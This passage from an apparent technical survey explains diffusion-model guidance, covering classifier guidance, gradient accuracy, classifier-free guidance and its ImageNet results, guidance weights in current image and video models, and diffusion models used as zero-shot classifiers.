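The correction doesn't help when the target lies in a separate cluster. In another of the paper's examples, the data form two equal clusters, one on each side of zero, and the reward is 0 for positive samples and −5 for negative ones. With λ = 1, the exact term would put 99.3% of samples on the positive side. The plug-in estimate puts 50% there for any finite k, because the reward is flat on both sides of zero and so has no gradient there. Running the sampler ten times and keeping the result with the highest reward works better, giving a positive sample 99.9% of the time.

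*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) reports a similar limit for images. With a face generator, existing methods, including Universal Guidance, failed when the desired sketch, text or layout was very different from the faces the generator makes without guidance.

An efficient method that samples exactly from q for every target is very unlikely to exist. Dandapanthula and Boffi cite 2026 proofs by Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi that exact sampling from q is NP-hard even for certain quadratic rewards.

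### Training the classifier on noisy data

A classifier trained on noisy images learns the average without computing it explicitly. Many clean images with different labels can lead to nearly the same noisy image, and the training loss is lowest when the classifier outputs each label's share among them, which is p(c | x_t). The classifier therefore depends on the data distribution and noise schedule used to train the generator, and a new condition needs a new classifier.

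A classifier trained only on clean images has no such information. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) compared such a classifier with one trained on noisy images, using synthetic pictures of four types of sports ball. The clean-trained classifier was right on 99.2% of clean images but on only 26.7% of noisy ones, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The noise-trained classifier was right on 64.1% of the noisy images. They then used each classifier to guide the same generator. Some runs also used Adam, an algorithm from neural-network training that averages successive gradients and rescales them.

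| Classifier trained on | Input during guidance | Samples in the target class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | noisy sample | 96.9% | 26.6 |
| Noisy images | expected clean sample | 81.3% | 38.1 |
| Clean images | noisy sample | 15.6% | 126.5 |
| Clean images | expected clean sample | 39.1% | 103.3 |
| Clean images | expected clean sample, with Adam | 85.9% | 24.3 |

The clean-trained classifier's pushes at successive steps were almost at right angles to one another, as random directions in a high-dimensional space would be. Each row of the table is based on only 64 images, and the guiding classifier was also used to score the results, so small differences mean little. But the gap between 96.9% and 15.6% is too large to be chance.

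Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, repeated the test on 64 × 64-pixel photographs of faces, with the label "female" as the condition. They trained two copies of a small image classifier, one on clean images and one on noisy images. As noise increased over the generator's 400 levels, the clean-trained classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter. Giving it the expected clean sample instead of the noisy image restored its accuracy, but its gradients still changed more from one noise level to the next than those of the noise-trained classifier.

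To steady the gradients, they replaced each one with a moving average that kept 99% of its previous value and added 1% of the new gradient. The average starts at zero, so guidance is weak in the first, noisiest steps, when the classifier's gradient is least reliable. They measured FID by comparing 50,176 generated faces with real images of the target class only. The clean-trained classifier with both changes reached 13.9, better than the noise-trained classifier at any scale they tried. With neither change, the clean-trained classifier's gradients disrupted sampling so badly that it produced no usable images.

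The result shows that guidance can produce good images even when its term differs from the exact one. The best run used a guidance scale of 150, whereas Bayes' rule gives 1, and the match to real images of the class came after tuning that scale. Someone who needs samples in the correct proportions could not rely on such tuning.

### Why an accurate classifier can guide badly

Even a classifier with nearly perfect probabilities at every noise level may have the wrong gradient. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, proved that this can happen for almost any data distribution in which the label is uncertain. Their proof multiplies the true probability of the label by

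1 + δ · sin(n · x_1)

where x_1 is the first coordinate of the sample. This adds a ripple of height δ and frequency n. As δ shrinks, the probabilities approach the true ones. The slope of the ripple is proportional to n · δ, however, so it need not shrink if the ripple becomes finer at the same time.

They tested the construction on 50-dimensional normally distributed data with two labels, where the true probability of the target label ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. They measured the classifier's error as the KL divergence between its probabilities and the true ones. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, exceeds this divergence by a constant. They measured the guidance term's error as the mean squared difference between the classifier's gradient and the true one.

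| Ripple height δ | Frequency n | Error in the probabilities | Error in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 10 | about 0.002 | about 0.343 |
| 1/n | 1,000 | about 0.0000002 | about 0.343 |
| 1/√n | 10 | about 0.02 | about 4 |
| 1/√n | 1,000 | about 0.002 | about 300 |

With δ = 1/n, the probabilities became ten thousand times more accurate, but the gradient became no more accurate. With δ = 1/√n, the probabilities became ten times more accurate, but the gradient error grew by a factor of about 75.

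Sahu and colleagues also proved that a small error in the classifier's probabilities does guarantee a small error in its gradient if the classifier is about as smooth as the true probabilities, which are themselves smoothed by the noise. When the KL divergence is ε², the squared gradient error is at most proportional to ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Cutting the squared error to a tenth can therefore require a hundredfold reduction in the KL divergence, and they show that the dependence on ε cannot be improved. They note that ordinary deep networks may violate one of the guarantee's conditions.

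Rippled classifiers are artificial, so their last experiment used real training. They trained two classifiers on noisy images of handwritten digits, with the same layers but different activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions between layers. One set of functions was smooth, and the other had kinks where the slope jumps. The classifiers' accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their cross-entropy losses were 0.4013 and 0.4018. The smooth classifier had smaller gradients and less curvature, and a larger share of the images it guided showed the intended digit, according to a third classifier trained separately on clean images. The two studies by Vaeth and colleagues lack such an independent evaluation. However, this comparison covers only one pair of networks, and changing the activation functions may alter more than smoothness.

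Training loss and accuracy are therefore poor criteria for choosing a guide.

### Learning the exact term

A reward such as "more blue" provides no labels for training a classifier. A natural substitute is to train a network to predict the final reward from the noisy sample by minimizing the squared error, and Lu and colleagues list several earlier methods that do so. Such a network learns the average reward, E[r(x_0) | x_t], but exact guidance requires log E[exp(r(x_0)) | x_t]. In the quadratic example, the network's gradient at x_t = 1 is −0.5, while the exact value is −0.25.

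Their own method, *contrastive energy prediction*, compares samples within a batch:

1. Draw K clean samples from the data and compute exp(r) for each. Dividing by the total gives each sample a share, and the shares add up to 1.
2. Add noise of the same level to all K samples.
3. Have a network assign a number to each noisy sample, and convert the K numbers into shares in the same way.
4. Adjust the network so that its shares match those of the clean samples, using the cross-entropy loss.

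The network sees only noisy samples, so its output for each one has to reflect the average of exp(r) over the clean samples that could have produced it. With unlimited data and capacity, the gradient of its output is the exact guidance term. Dividing by the total in step 1 keeps training stable but introduces a bias that shrinks as K grows.

For class labels, the method performed about as well as ordinary classifier guidance on ImageNet. At 256 × 256 pixels and 250 steps, its FID was 4.74, compared with 4.59 for the classifier, on a generator trained with labels, and 32.53, compared with 33.03, on a generator trained without them. Lu and colleagues also turned images red, green or blue without changing the generator, but they needed to train a separate guide for each colour. They also used the method to choose actions for simulated robots, which is close to planning.

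Guo and colleagues learn h from the generator alone. They run it many times without guidance, record whether each run ends in S, and train a network to predict that result from the intermediate samples. Since an accurate estimate of h can still have a poor gradient, they train a second network to estimate the gradient from how h and the sample change together over small denoising steps. Both networks are specific to that generator, so replacing it would require retraining them.

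Another approach changes how the generator is trained. *REPA-G* (Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) guides image generators that were also trained to make their internal features for a noisy image match a separate encoder's features for the clean image. During sampling, it pushes the generator's features towards those of a reference photo. With a generator trained without this extra task, guiding by all the photo's features worsened FID from 45.02 to 71.35, so here guidance works only if the generator was trained this way.

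### Estimating the value function during sampling

Methods from 2026 that start from optimal control still have to estimate the gradient of the value function. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026) identifies this as the central difficulty, since the pretrained model supplies everything else. It uses a network that jumps from x_t to a random clean sample in one step, so averaging over many samples takes less compute. As the number of samples grows, the estimate approaches the exact gradient.

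*Steepest Guidance* (2026) estimates the term without the reward's gradient. If the noise has variance v_t and the process doesn't fade the image, the exact term equals

(E_r[x_0 | x_t] − x̂_0) / v_t

where E_r is the average over possible clean samples after weighting each one by exp(r). In the quadratic example, the weighted average at x_t = 1 is 0.25 and x̂_0 is 0.5, which gives −0.25 again. The formula also works for a reward that is flat on both sides of zero, where the plug-in gradient vanishes. Its weakness is rare success: if one clean sample in a thousand earns a high reward, a small batch will usually contain none, and the estimate will miss the target.

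*Variational Optimal Control for Diffusion Guidance* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) derives its method from the exact value function but estimates that function by scoring the expected clean sample. On an ImageNet generator, the method lowered FID from 7.58 to 4.44 with 25 sampling steps and from 2.27 to 2.04 with 250. The paper states that its error bound does not cover the bias of that estimate, so the lower FID does not show that the samples follow the distribution from which the method was derived.

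## How does classifier-free guidance work without a classifier?

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) removed the separate classifier from guidance. The method runs the diffusion model twice at each denoising step, once with the condition and once without, and pushes the sample along the difference between the two predictions.

### Why remove the classifier?

One reason was practical: the noise-level classifier is an extra model to train.

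The other reason was that classifier guidance might improve the metrics for image quality without making the images look better. An *adversarial attack* follows a classifier's gradient to make small changes to an image until the classifier outputs the label the attacker wants, even though a person may see no difference. Classifier guidance also moves an image along a classifier's gradient, and the metrics FID and Inception Score both depend on an image classifier, so guided images could score better by fooling classifiers. Inception Score is especially vulnerable because it rewards confident labels. Ho and Salimans also noted that classifier guidance resembles the training of GANs, whose generators learn from the gradient of a network that scores their images. GANs were already known to do well on these metrics.

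If a method without classifier gradients improved the scores in the same way, the improvement would not require fooling a classifier.

### Training one network to make two predictions

A generator trained with labels takes the condition c as an input. Classifier-free guidance adds one operation to its training, *condition dropout*, which sometimes replaces c with a blank condition, written ∅:

1. Draw a clean image x_0 and its condition c from the training data.
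2. With probability p_uncond, replace c with ∅.
3. Draw a noise level t and noise ε, and compute x_t.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error between its prediction ε̂(x_t, t, c) and ε.

The images paired with ∅ are a random sample of the whole data set, so the best prediction for ∅ is the average noise over all classes, which is the unconditional prediction. One network therefore learns both the conditional and unconditional predictions with no extra parameters. Two separate networks would also work, but Ho and Salimans chose joint training because it was simpler.

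In the one-dimensional example, the data are −1 and +1 and the noise has variance 1. A training sample that lands at x = 0 contains noise of −1 if it started at +1, and noise of +1 if it started at −1. With the label "right", every sample at x = 0 started at +1, so the network learns to predict −1. With ∅, the two cases are equally common, so the network learns to predict 0, which minimizes the squared error.

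### Combining the predictions

Each sampling step then works as follows:

1. Run the network on x_t with the condition c to get ε̂_c.
2. Run it on the same x_t with ∅ to get ε̂_∅.
3. Compute ε̂_guided = ε̂_∅ + γ · (ε̂_c − ε̂_∅).
4. Take the usual DDPM or DDIM step with ε̂_guided in place of ε̂.

Dividing the formula in step 3 by −√(1 − ᾱ_t) turns the predicted noise into scores:

guided score = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + γ · [∇ log p_t(x_t | c) − ∇ log p_t(x_t)]

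By Bayes' rule, the bracketed difference equals ∇ log p_t(c | x_t), the gradient that classifier guidance takes from a classifier for noisy inputs. The two predictions therefore define an *implicit classifier*, although when a learned network makes them, their difference need not be the gradient of any function.

The match holds in the example, where the noise variance is 1. The score is then the negative of the predicted noise, so the push is the noise predicted without the condition minus the noise predicted with it.

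| x | Predicted noise with "right" | Predicted noise with ∅ | Push | Expected clean sample at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 | −1.036 | 1.964 | 4.93 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.036 | 0.036 | 1.07 |

At each point, the push equals the gradient of the exact classifier, so the overshoot at γ = 3 is the same as with a classifier.

The formula in step 3 can also be written as γ · ε̂_c − (γ − 1) · ε̂_∅, so the unconditional prediction has a negative weight when γ is above 1. Ho and Salimans use this to explain guidance intuitively, as raising the sample's likelihood under the condition while lowering its likelihood under the data as a whole.

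"Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance" adds that a generator with only a few classes could work without the blank condition, because the unconditional density is the sum of the class densities, weighted by how common each class is. This takes one network pass per class. It also requires the probability of each class given x_t, which can't be found from a single evaluation of the class scores.

### One method, several ways to count the weight

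Ho and Salimans write the guided prediction as (1 + w) · ε̂_c − w · ε̂_∅, so w = 0 is plain conditional sampling and γ = 1 + w. Most recent papers multiply the difference between the two predictions by the weight, as in step 3, so their weight is γ. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) calls it λ, and *P-Guide* (2026), a paper on faster guidance, calls it w. A weight of 3 means γ = 4 in Ho and Salimans's paper and γ = 3 in most others. On a generator trained with labels, a classifier scale s corresponds to γ = 1 + s.

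### The ImageNet experiments

Ho and Salimans reused the architecture and training settings of Dhariwal and Nichol, who had tuned them for classifier guidance. They trained the generator for 400,000 steps on 64 × 64-pixel images and for 2.7 million steps on 128 × 128-pixel images, then scored 50,000 samples at each weight. With 256 sampling steps, the larger size gave these results:

| γ | FID | Inception Score |
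|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both Inception Score and FID. Beyond γ = 1.3, Inception Score kept rising while FID got worse, and by γ = 2 FID was worse than without guidance. The samples became less varied as γ rose, and strongly guided images had saturated colours. The best FID was 2.43, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier-guided model at this size. At 64 × 64 pixels, the best FID was 1.55, at γ = 1.1, compared with 1.80 without guidance.

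Ho and Salimans trained 64 × 64 models with dropout probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the best FIDs were 1.55, 1.62 and 1.91, respectively. A higher dropout probability also weakened the effect of guidance at the same γ, so it is fairer to compare the models at a similar Inception Score. At a score of about 131, their FIDs were 7.19, 7.73 and 9.13. Ho and Salimans regard 0.1 and 0.2 as about equally good and conclude that the unconditional prediction needs only a small part of the network's capacity. The 2021 workshop version of their paper reported only 0.1, which is still common. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists it for all three of the model's main training stages.

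#### Does this settle the adversarial question?

The experiments show that FID and Inception Score can improve without a classifier gradient. They don't rule out that, in classifier guidance, the gradient raised these scores without making the images better. Both methods also have a similar problem at large guidance weights, where variety falls as Inception Score rises.

Newer metrics have a related weakness. Text-to-image researchers now often use *preference models*, networks trained on people's choices between images to predict which ones people will like. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that several of these models give higher scores at large guidance weights even when the images are visibly damaged. For the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse", raising the weight from 5.5 to 20 increased the score from one preference model, HPS v2, from 31.45 to 32.60, although the image got worse. The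 paper suggests that people tend to choose colourful images, so the models learn to give higher scores to the saturated colours that strong guidance produces.

This bias can make a new guidance method look better than it is. *Guidance Matters* examined eight methods, including one designed to raise the scores without improving the images. It measured how far each method moves the prediction along the difference ε̂_c − ε̂_∅, which gives an effective guidance weight, and then compared the method with ordinary classifier-free guidance at that weight. All eight methods won far fewer comparisons than they had against guidance at the usual weight, so much of their apparent advantage had come from stronger guidance.

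### Two network passes per step

At each step, classifier-free guidance runs the whole generator twice, while classifier guidance runs it once, along with a classifier that can be much smaller. Ho and Salimans therefore consider it fair to compare their 128-step runs, which use 256 network passes, with a classifier-guided run of about 256 steps. Their best FID with 128 steps was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 from classifier guidance.

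Many current systems avoid the second pass by training a model to produce the guided result directly. ByteDance's image editor *SeedEdit 3.0* (2025) takes the guidance weight as an extra input, so the user can still change it, and runs about twice as fast. The student version of the avatar video model *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) learned to reproduce guidance at a weight of 3 and samples without the guidance formula.

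### How current models use it

*P-Guide* calls classifier-free guidance the dominant technique for controllable generation with diffusion models and their close relatives, and lists Stable Diffusion, Imagen, DALL·E 2 and FLUX among the models that use it. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov et al., 2026) tested eleven pretrained models that use it to generate images, video, audio, human motion and simulated environments.

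Recent releases use much larger weights than the 1.3 that gave the best FID on ImageNet. The table gives the default or published weights of six models. The weights for LTX-2.5, Wan2.2-VACE and HunyuanVideo 1.5 come from *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026), a comparison of video generators. The weight for Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes from Backour and colleagues, the one for Microsoft's image model Lens from the company's report *Lens* (2026), and the one for Motif-Video 2B from the technical report *Motif-Video 2B* (2026).

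| Model | Output | Guidance weight |
|---|---|---|
| LTX-2.5 | video | 3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | images | 4.5 |
| Lens | images | 5 |
| Wan2.2-VACE | video | 5 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | video | 6 |
| Motif-Video 2B | video | 8 |

The gap between 1.3 and these weights comes partly from the choice of metric. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Backour and colleagues found the best FID at a weight of 1.6 and the best match between image and text, as measured by the CLIP model, at 11.5. The published 4.5 was not the best weight for any metric they tried. They suspect developers mostly choose weights by looking at the images. This fits their informal blind comparison, in which 41 people cast 1,458 votes and rated images made at a weight of 4.14 clearly higher than images made at 1.6.

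Other uses call for less guidance. *Fast and Useful* (2026) trained photo classifiers on generated images of 100 ImageNet classes. With images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy was 52.1% at a guidance weight of 2 and 32.9% at 7.5. Loss of variety is a likely cause, since a classifier learns little from many similar pictures of the same class. Ho and Salimans warned that reduced diversity could do harm where some kinds of data are already underrepresented.

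The weight can also change during sampling. According to *Get the Next Moment Right*, LTX-Video 0.9.8 uses the weights 1, 1, 6, 8, 6, 1 and 1 in turn during its first stage, so guidance acts only in the middle. At a weight of 1 the unconditional prediction cancels out, so one network pass is enough. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Backour and colleagues found that guiding only at intermediate noise levels, with the weight still at 4.5, lowered FID from 20.58 to 15.80 but slightly worsened the match between image and text.

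Guidance can also be used during training. Qwen-Image-2.0 was trained partly with reinforcement learning, in which reward models scored its images and training made high-scoring images more likely. According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, the developers generated these images with guidance because better images gave more reliable rewards, but they left the unconditional prediction out of the training objective to save computation.

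### Only conditions from training

Classifier-free guidance uses a prediction that the generator makes with c as an input, so it only works for kinds of condition the generator was trained on. A generator trained with class labels can be guided towards any of its classes by changing the label, but it can't be guided by a caption at any value of γ because it has no input for one. Adding a new kind of condition requires training the generator further. With classifier guidance, a classifier can be trained for the new condition later, without changing the generator.

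Condition dropout also determines which parts of a condition a user can weight separately. *UniVL* (2026) describes an image generator whose condition is itself an image. Two encoders turn that image into two sets of features. Training drops the whole condition, the first set or the second set, each with a probability of 0.1. The generator therefore learns to make predictions with either or both sets missing, so the user can weight each set separately. The paper's experiments left these weights at their default of 1.

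Text makes the restriction less severe, because a model trained on captions accepts any sentence as its condition. Text conditions built into the model can also work better than an external guide. OpenAI's early text-to-image model GLIDE could use either classifier-free guidance or the gradient of CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. According to the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026), classifier-free guidance produced more realistic images and did better in human evaluations.

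*Generative Models* attributes this advantage to p(x_t | c) having to account for the whole structure of the image. A classifier can ignore most of that structure, which is consistent with Dhariwal and Nichol's unconvincing corgi images. The explanation applies only to learned models, because with exact models both methods would have the same guidance term.

A sentence cannot express every target, however, and developers still add outside guides to finished models. One example is WMReward, which *Get the Next Moment Right* tested on three video generators without changing their weights. Its reward comes from V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts how a video will continue, and its gradient pushes each video towards motion that V-JEPA 2 can predict. WMReward also generates 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest reward. On a test of physical common sense in videos made from text, scored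 from 0 to 1, the results were mixed:

| Generator | Without WMReward | With WMReward |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| MAGI-1 | 0.508 | 0.496 |
| Wan2.2-VACE | 0.496 | 0.467 |

The developers of a competing method made the comparison, and their method scored higher on all three generators. Their explanation is that the reward scores a whole video without specifying which event should come next, and that it has little to steer towards when the generator rarely produces the expected event.

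## What does the implicit classifier classify?

Classifier-free guidance does not train a classifier, but it uses the gradient of an implicit one. If its conditional and unconditional scores are exact, then by Bayes' rule their difference is the gradient of log p(c | x_t) with respect to x_t. The implicit classifier is therefore p(c | x_t), the probability that the clean image behind x_t matches the condition c. A perfect noise-level classifier would give the same probability. It depends on all the training data, not only the images that match c.

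### A ratio with a ceiling

The implicit classifier comes from a ratio of two densities, and Bayes' rule gives that ratio a second form:

log [p_t(x_t | c) / p_t(x_t)] = log [p_t(c | x_t) / p(c)]

Information theorists call this quantity the *pointwise mutual information* between the sample and the condition. It is positive when x_t makes c more probable than its overall frequency p(c), and negative when x_t makes it less probable. Its gradient with respect to x_t is the guidance term. *DiffusionPID* (2024) uses pointwise mutual information to measure how strongly each part of an image depends on the prompt, assuming that the generator is an optimal denoiser.

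A probability cannot exceed 1, so the pointwise mutual information cannot exceed log 1/p(c). This ceiling is 0.69 for a condition that half the data meet and 6.9 for one of 1,000 equally common classes. In the one-dimensional example, the value at x = 2 is 0.68, so close to the ceiling that the push there is only 0.036. The pointwise mutual information has no lower limit. At x = −2 it is −3.3, and the push is 1.96.

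### Why the other training images matter

If the left-hand component becomes nine times as common as the right-hand one and both bell curves stay the same, the conditional score for "right" is still 1 − x. But a sample at x = 0 now has only a 10% probability of belonging to the right-hand component, so the unconditional score there falls from 0 to −0.8, and the difference between the two scores rises from 1 to 1.8.

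| x | Probability of "right", equal shares | Push, equal shares | Probability of "right", 10% share | Push, 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1.1 | 90% | 0.2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.036 | 85.8% | 0.28 |

At γ = 1, reducing the class's share of the training data to 10% has no effect on the samples. The stronger push exactly offsets the lower unconditional score, so the guided score at x = 0 is 1 in both cases. At γ = 3, the guided score there is 3 with equal shares and 4.6 with the 10% share. Adding images of other kinds to the training data can therefore change how strongly guidance pushes towards a class, even if that class's own images stay the same.

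The push also depends on what other images are in the data. In a collection of dog photographs, the alternatives to "corgi" are other breeds, so the push stays strong until the picture has the features that separate corgis from other dogs. If the rest of the collection were vehicles, anything resembling a dog would make "corgi" almost certain, and the push would fade much sooner.

### The probability of a caption

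For a class label, p(c) is the share of training images with that label. For free text, p(c | x_t) is the probability that an image carries exactly this caption. If a caption occurs once among a billion training pairs, p(c) is one in a billion and the ceiling, −ln p(c), is 20.7. Many user prompts never occur in the training data, so the implicit classifier would give them a probability of zero for every image.

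The ratio of densities avoids this problem because it doesn't need p(c). The network makes a conditional prediction for any text, including text it has never seen. The ratio is an image's density among the images the generator would make for the prompt, divided by its density among all the images the generator would make.

Paraphrases show why the ratio is the better interpretation. If people write "a dog on a beach" and "a beach with a dog" equally often for the same kinds of photograph, p(c | x) for each caption is half what it would be if everyone used one wording. p(c) is also halved, so the ratio and its gradient stay the same. Wording affects guidance only if people use the two phrases for different pictures, or if the network responds to them differently.

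### Measuring the classifier with denoising errors

Guidance uses only the gradient of the log-ratio. To find out which condition the implicit classifier favours for a given image, we need the ratio itself. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, give an exact formula for a clean image x_0:

log p(x_0 | c) − log p(x_0) = ½ ∫ E[ ‖ε − ε̂_∅‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_c‖² ] dλ

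Here λ is log(ᾱ_t/(1 − ᾱ_t)), the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, and E is the average over random noise ε. The integral adds up, over all noise levels, how much the condition reduces the squared error in predicting the noise added to the image. For the clean sample +1 and the condition "right", the conditional prediction is always correct, and the integral equals log 2, its largest possible value.

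When several labels compete for the same image, the unconditional error is the same for all of them and cancels. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned this into a method called Diffusion Classifier:

1. Add noise of a random level to the test image.
2. Have the generator predict the noise once for each candidate label.
3. Repeat with new noise and average the squared errors for each label.
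4. Choose the label with the lowest average error.

The method treats all candidate labels as equally common, so its probabilities depend on which labels are in the list and not on how often each appears in the training data. It also uses the same noise samples for every label, because the error varies far more between noise samples than between labels. Classifying one pet photograph took 18 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and one ImageNet photograph, with 1,000 candidate classes, took about 1,000 seconds.

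When choosing the best image for a given caption, the unconditional error matters because it differs between images. *Are Diffusion Models Vision-And-Language Reasoners?* (2023) found that the raw error depends almost entirely on the image, so an image that is easy to denoise can score best whatever the caption. The paper normalised by the unconditional error, which recovers the pointwise mutual information.

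### How accurate is it?

Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 on eight image collections without any further training. They compared it with two versions of CLIP.

| Test set | Stable Diffusion 2.0 | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 75.6% | 97.3% |
| Pets | 87.3% | 85.4% | 94.6% |
| Food | 77.7% | 81.1% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 61.4% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
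| ObjectNet | 43.4% | 40.0% | 69.2% |

The generator beat the smaller CLIP model on seven of the eight collections and lost to the larger one on all eight. The three models had different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The test images were also unusual for Stable Diffusion, since only 3.4% of the ImageNet images would have passed the filters that selected its training data.

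A fairer test used DiT, a class-conditional generator trained only on ImageNet, and classifiers trained on the same labelled photographs. DiT's accuracy was 79.1%, between ResNet-101 at 77.7% and ViT-B/16, the best of the ordinary classifiers, at 81.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong, DiT scored 30.2% and ViT-B/16 scored 20.8%. Li and colleagues found no comparable advantage on two other shifted test sets. They suggest that DiT may do well on ImageNet-A because its errors differ from the ResNet-50's.

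In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Clark and Jaini (2023) independently developed a similar method and tested it with Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 13 image datasets. On small images, Imagen was often more accurate than a large CLIP model, scoring 84.3% to CLIP's 68.6% on CIFAR-100 and 62.7% to 21.5% on photographs of house numbers. On higher-resolution food photographs, CLIP scored 93.3% and Imagen, which worked at 64 × 64 pixels, scored 68.4%.

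Clark and Jaini also found that Imagen's two high-resolution stages classify poorly. These stages rely so heavily on their low-resolution input image that the text hardly changes their predictions. The predictions therefore give a classifier little basis for choosing between texts, and the guidance term is small for the same reason.

#### Shape and texture

*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tests classifiers on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. The *shape bias* is the share of decisions that follow the shape, among those that follow either the shape or the texture. Imagen scored 99% and Stable Diffusion 93%, close to the human average of 96%. CLIP scored 57% or 80%, depending on the prompts, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 21%.

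Part of the effect may come from the noise, which hides fine texture before it hides shape. Training the ResNet-50 on noisy images raised its shape bias to 57%, and adding noise to the test images as well raised it to 78%. But Parti, an image generator that is not a diffusion model, had a shape bias of 92% in the same study, so noise can't be the only cause.

These results may help explain Dhariwal and Nichol's unconvincing corgis, since an implicit classifier that relies on shape would need more than patches of the right texture to identify a corgi. But none of these studies tested that explanation on guided samples.

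Across 17 collections of distorted images, Imagen's accuracy was 71%, the same as CLIP's with its best set of prompts, while the much larger ViT-22B classifier reached 80%. Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti all did much worse than people on rotated images, and they also drew rotated objects poorly when prompted to.

#### When the background misleads

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compares generative and ordinary classifiers trained from scratch on the same data, in which a feature such as the background usually, but not always, goes with the label. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, the diffusion classifier was right on 79.4% of images in the worst-performing group, compared with 32.9% for the best of four ordinary methods. On tissue slides from a hospital that was not in the training data, the figures were 90.8% and 78.3%. But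 the best ordinary method was better at predicting hair colour on ordinary test images, scoring 94.1% to the diffusion classifier's 91.2%.

One proposed explanation is that an ordinary classifier learns little more from an image once the background alone gives the right label, while a generator has to model the whole image. But in a simplified example with normally distributed features, making the reliable feature noisier caused the generative classifier to do worse than the ordinary one, so neither kind is always better.

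Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, found the opposite pattern with large pretrained models. Replacing the backgrounds of photographs with conflicting textures lowered the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 2 from 91.4% to 72.4%, while OpenCLIP fell only from 97.5% to 90.1%. The two studies measure different things, because Li, Kumar and Pathak changed the training objective and kept the data the same, whereas Fathi and colleagues compared two pretrained models with different training data. Fathi and colleagues also point to the scoring rule, which adds up the error over all pixels, so a large background can outweigh a small object. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to errors on the object.

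#### Which object is red?

*Attribute binding* means connecting a property with the right object. Clark and Jaini tested it on computer-generated scenes with two objects, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. When the prompt described both objects, as in "a small yellow object and a large gray object", Imagen scored 100% for shape and colour together, and CLIP scored 54%. When the prompt described only one object, Imagen's accuracy fell to 73% for choosing its colour and 66% for its shape. For size and position, Imagen was close to guessing. A frequent error was choosing the colour of the larger object.

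Fathi and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of two fruits in their natural colours, one of which the prompt named. Stable Diffusion 2 chose the correct colour in 21.2% of cases and the other fruit's colour in 64.0%. OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder, was worse, at 11.2% and 86.7%. With unnatural colours, such as purple bananas, both models chose correctly in about 62% of cases. The word "strawberry" implies red, so the prompt "a yellow strawberry" can account for both a red strawberry and a yellow fruit beside it. An image can therefore have a high ratio for a prompt that describes it wrongly.

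Results also depend on the benchmark. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Stable Diffusion with five CLIP models on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The diffusion models were better at judging positions, but CLIP usually did better on the other tasks, especially counting.

### Was the warning justified?

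Ho and Salimans warned that inverting a generator with Bayes' rule might produce a poor classifier. They cited a 2004 study by Grandvalet and Bengio in which classifiers trained directly usually beat those derived from generators, even when the generator had exactly the right form for the data. They also cited 2007 work by Grünwald and Langford, according to which a classifier derived from a misspecified generator, one that cannot represent the true distribution, may not reach the best achievable accuracy even with unlimited data.

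The ImageNet results show that such classifiers can be accurate. DiT came within about two percentage points of the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier trained on the same photographs, and some diffusion classifiers handle misleading backgrounds better than ordinary ones do.

But the way researchers obtained these accuracies supports the concern about misspecification. If the generators were exact, no weighting of the noise levels could give a more accurate classifier than the one the likelihood requires. On DiT, Li and colleagues got 74.0% with the weighting from the likelihood bound and 79.1% by weighting all levels equally. Clark and Jaini chose weights that favour low noise after studying CIFAR-100. Jeong and colleagues learned new weights for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium from 5% of the test collection and reached 98% on one binding task, against a baseline of 63%.

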